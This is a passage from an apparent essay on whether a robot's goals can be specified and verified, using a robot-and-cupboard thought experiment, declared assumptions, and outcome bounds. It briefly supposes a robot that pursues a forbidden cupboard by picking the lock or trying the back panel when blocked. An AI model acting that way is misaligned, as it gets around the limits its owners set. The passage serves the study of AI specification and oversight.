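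Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is decisive only against accounts that claim to assume nothing. The buyer could write: "Assuming that the robot knows the layout and gets more of its own reward than it would by choosing at random, going right gives it less reward than going left on the dry floor." Because the robot has just two options, its behavior determines whether this is true. Two inspectors who accept the assumptions will reach the same verdict, and two who reach different verdicts can see which assumption to argue about. A bridge's load limit similarly holds only if the steel is as strong as the calculation assumes.

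A declared assumption can be false of the particular robot, unlike charity on the interpretivist's account. The misinformed robot meets the condition as written, but the buyer ends up with a robot that wants the cupboard. This failure is easier to look for than a hidden goal, because the contract depends on the robot knowing the layout, and someone can check this by telling it to fetch something from the cupboard, provided it follows instructions.

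Some assumptions are harder to check. For example, nobody has an independent way to establish that a language model does better than chance by its own reward, if it has one. Declaring this assumption makes the condition well-posed for such systems but gives little reason to believe the verdict.

### Specifying outcomes instead

The last position is that the buyer should never have mentioned goals. If the cupboard holds glassware, a robot that slips into it breaks as much as one that drives in on purpose. The buyer wants the glasses intact, and a limit on the probability of entering the cupboard specifies this directly. The limit depends only on the policy, and anyone can test it without settling what it means to want something. If the aim is to protect the glasses, the outcome bound is also right in the cases where it seemed to go wrong. It should fail both the workbench robot on the slippery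 floor and the jammed robot after somebody swaps the cupboard and the workbench.

This works only for the listed environments. People talk about goals partly because they expect a goal to carry over to unlisted situations, and accidents carry over differently from pursuit. Suppose two robots each get into the cupboard on 1% of trips, one by skidding and the other by picking the lock. If the buyer puts a mat in front of the door, the skidding robot will stop getting in, but the lock-picking robot may try the back panel. It will also try again if it has time. At a 1% chance per attempt, a robot that can try 300 times a day has a 95% chance of getting in by evening, while a robot that passes the cupboard only once, on its way to work, still has a 1% chance of skidding in.

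The buyer can write some of this into the bound by covering a whole day and listing floors with mats, back panels and blocked workbenches. A bound on adaptation would also help, because it tests whether the robot finds another way in, as the lock-picking robot does. These additions are still behavioral specifications, and they cover only the changes that somebody thought of. For other changes, the buyer has to rely on a claim about what the robot is pursuing, with its assumptions stated.
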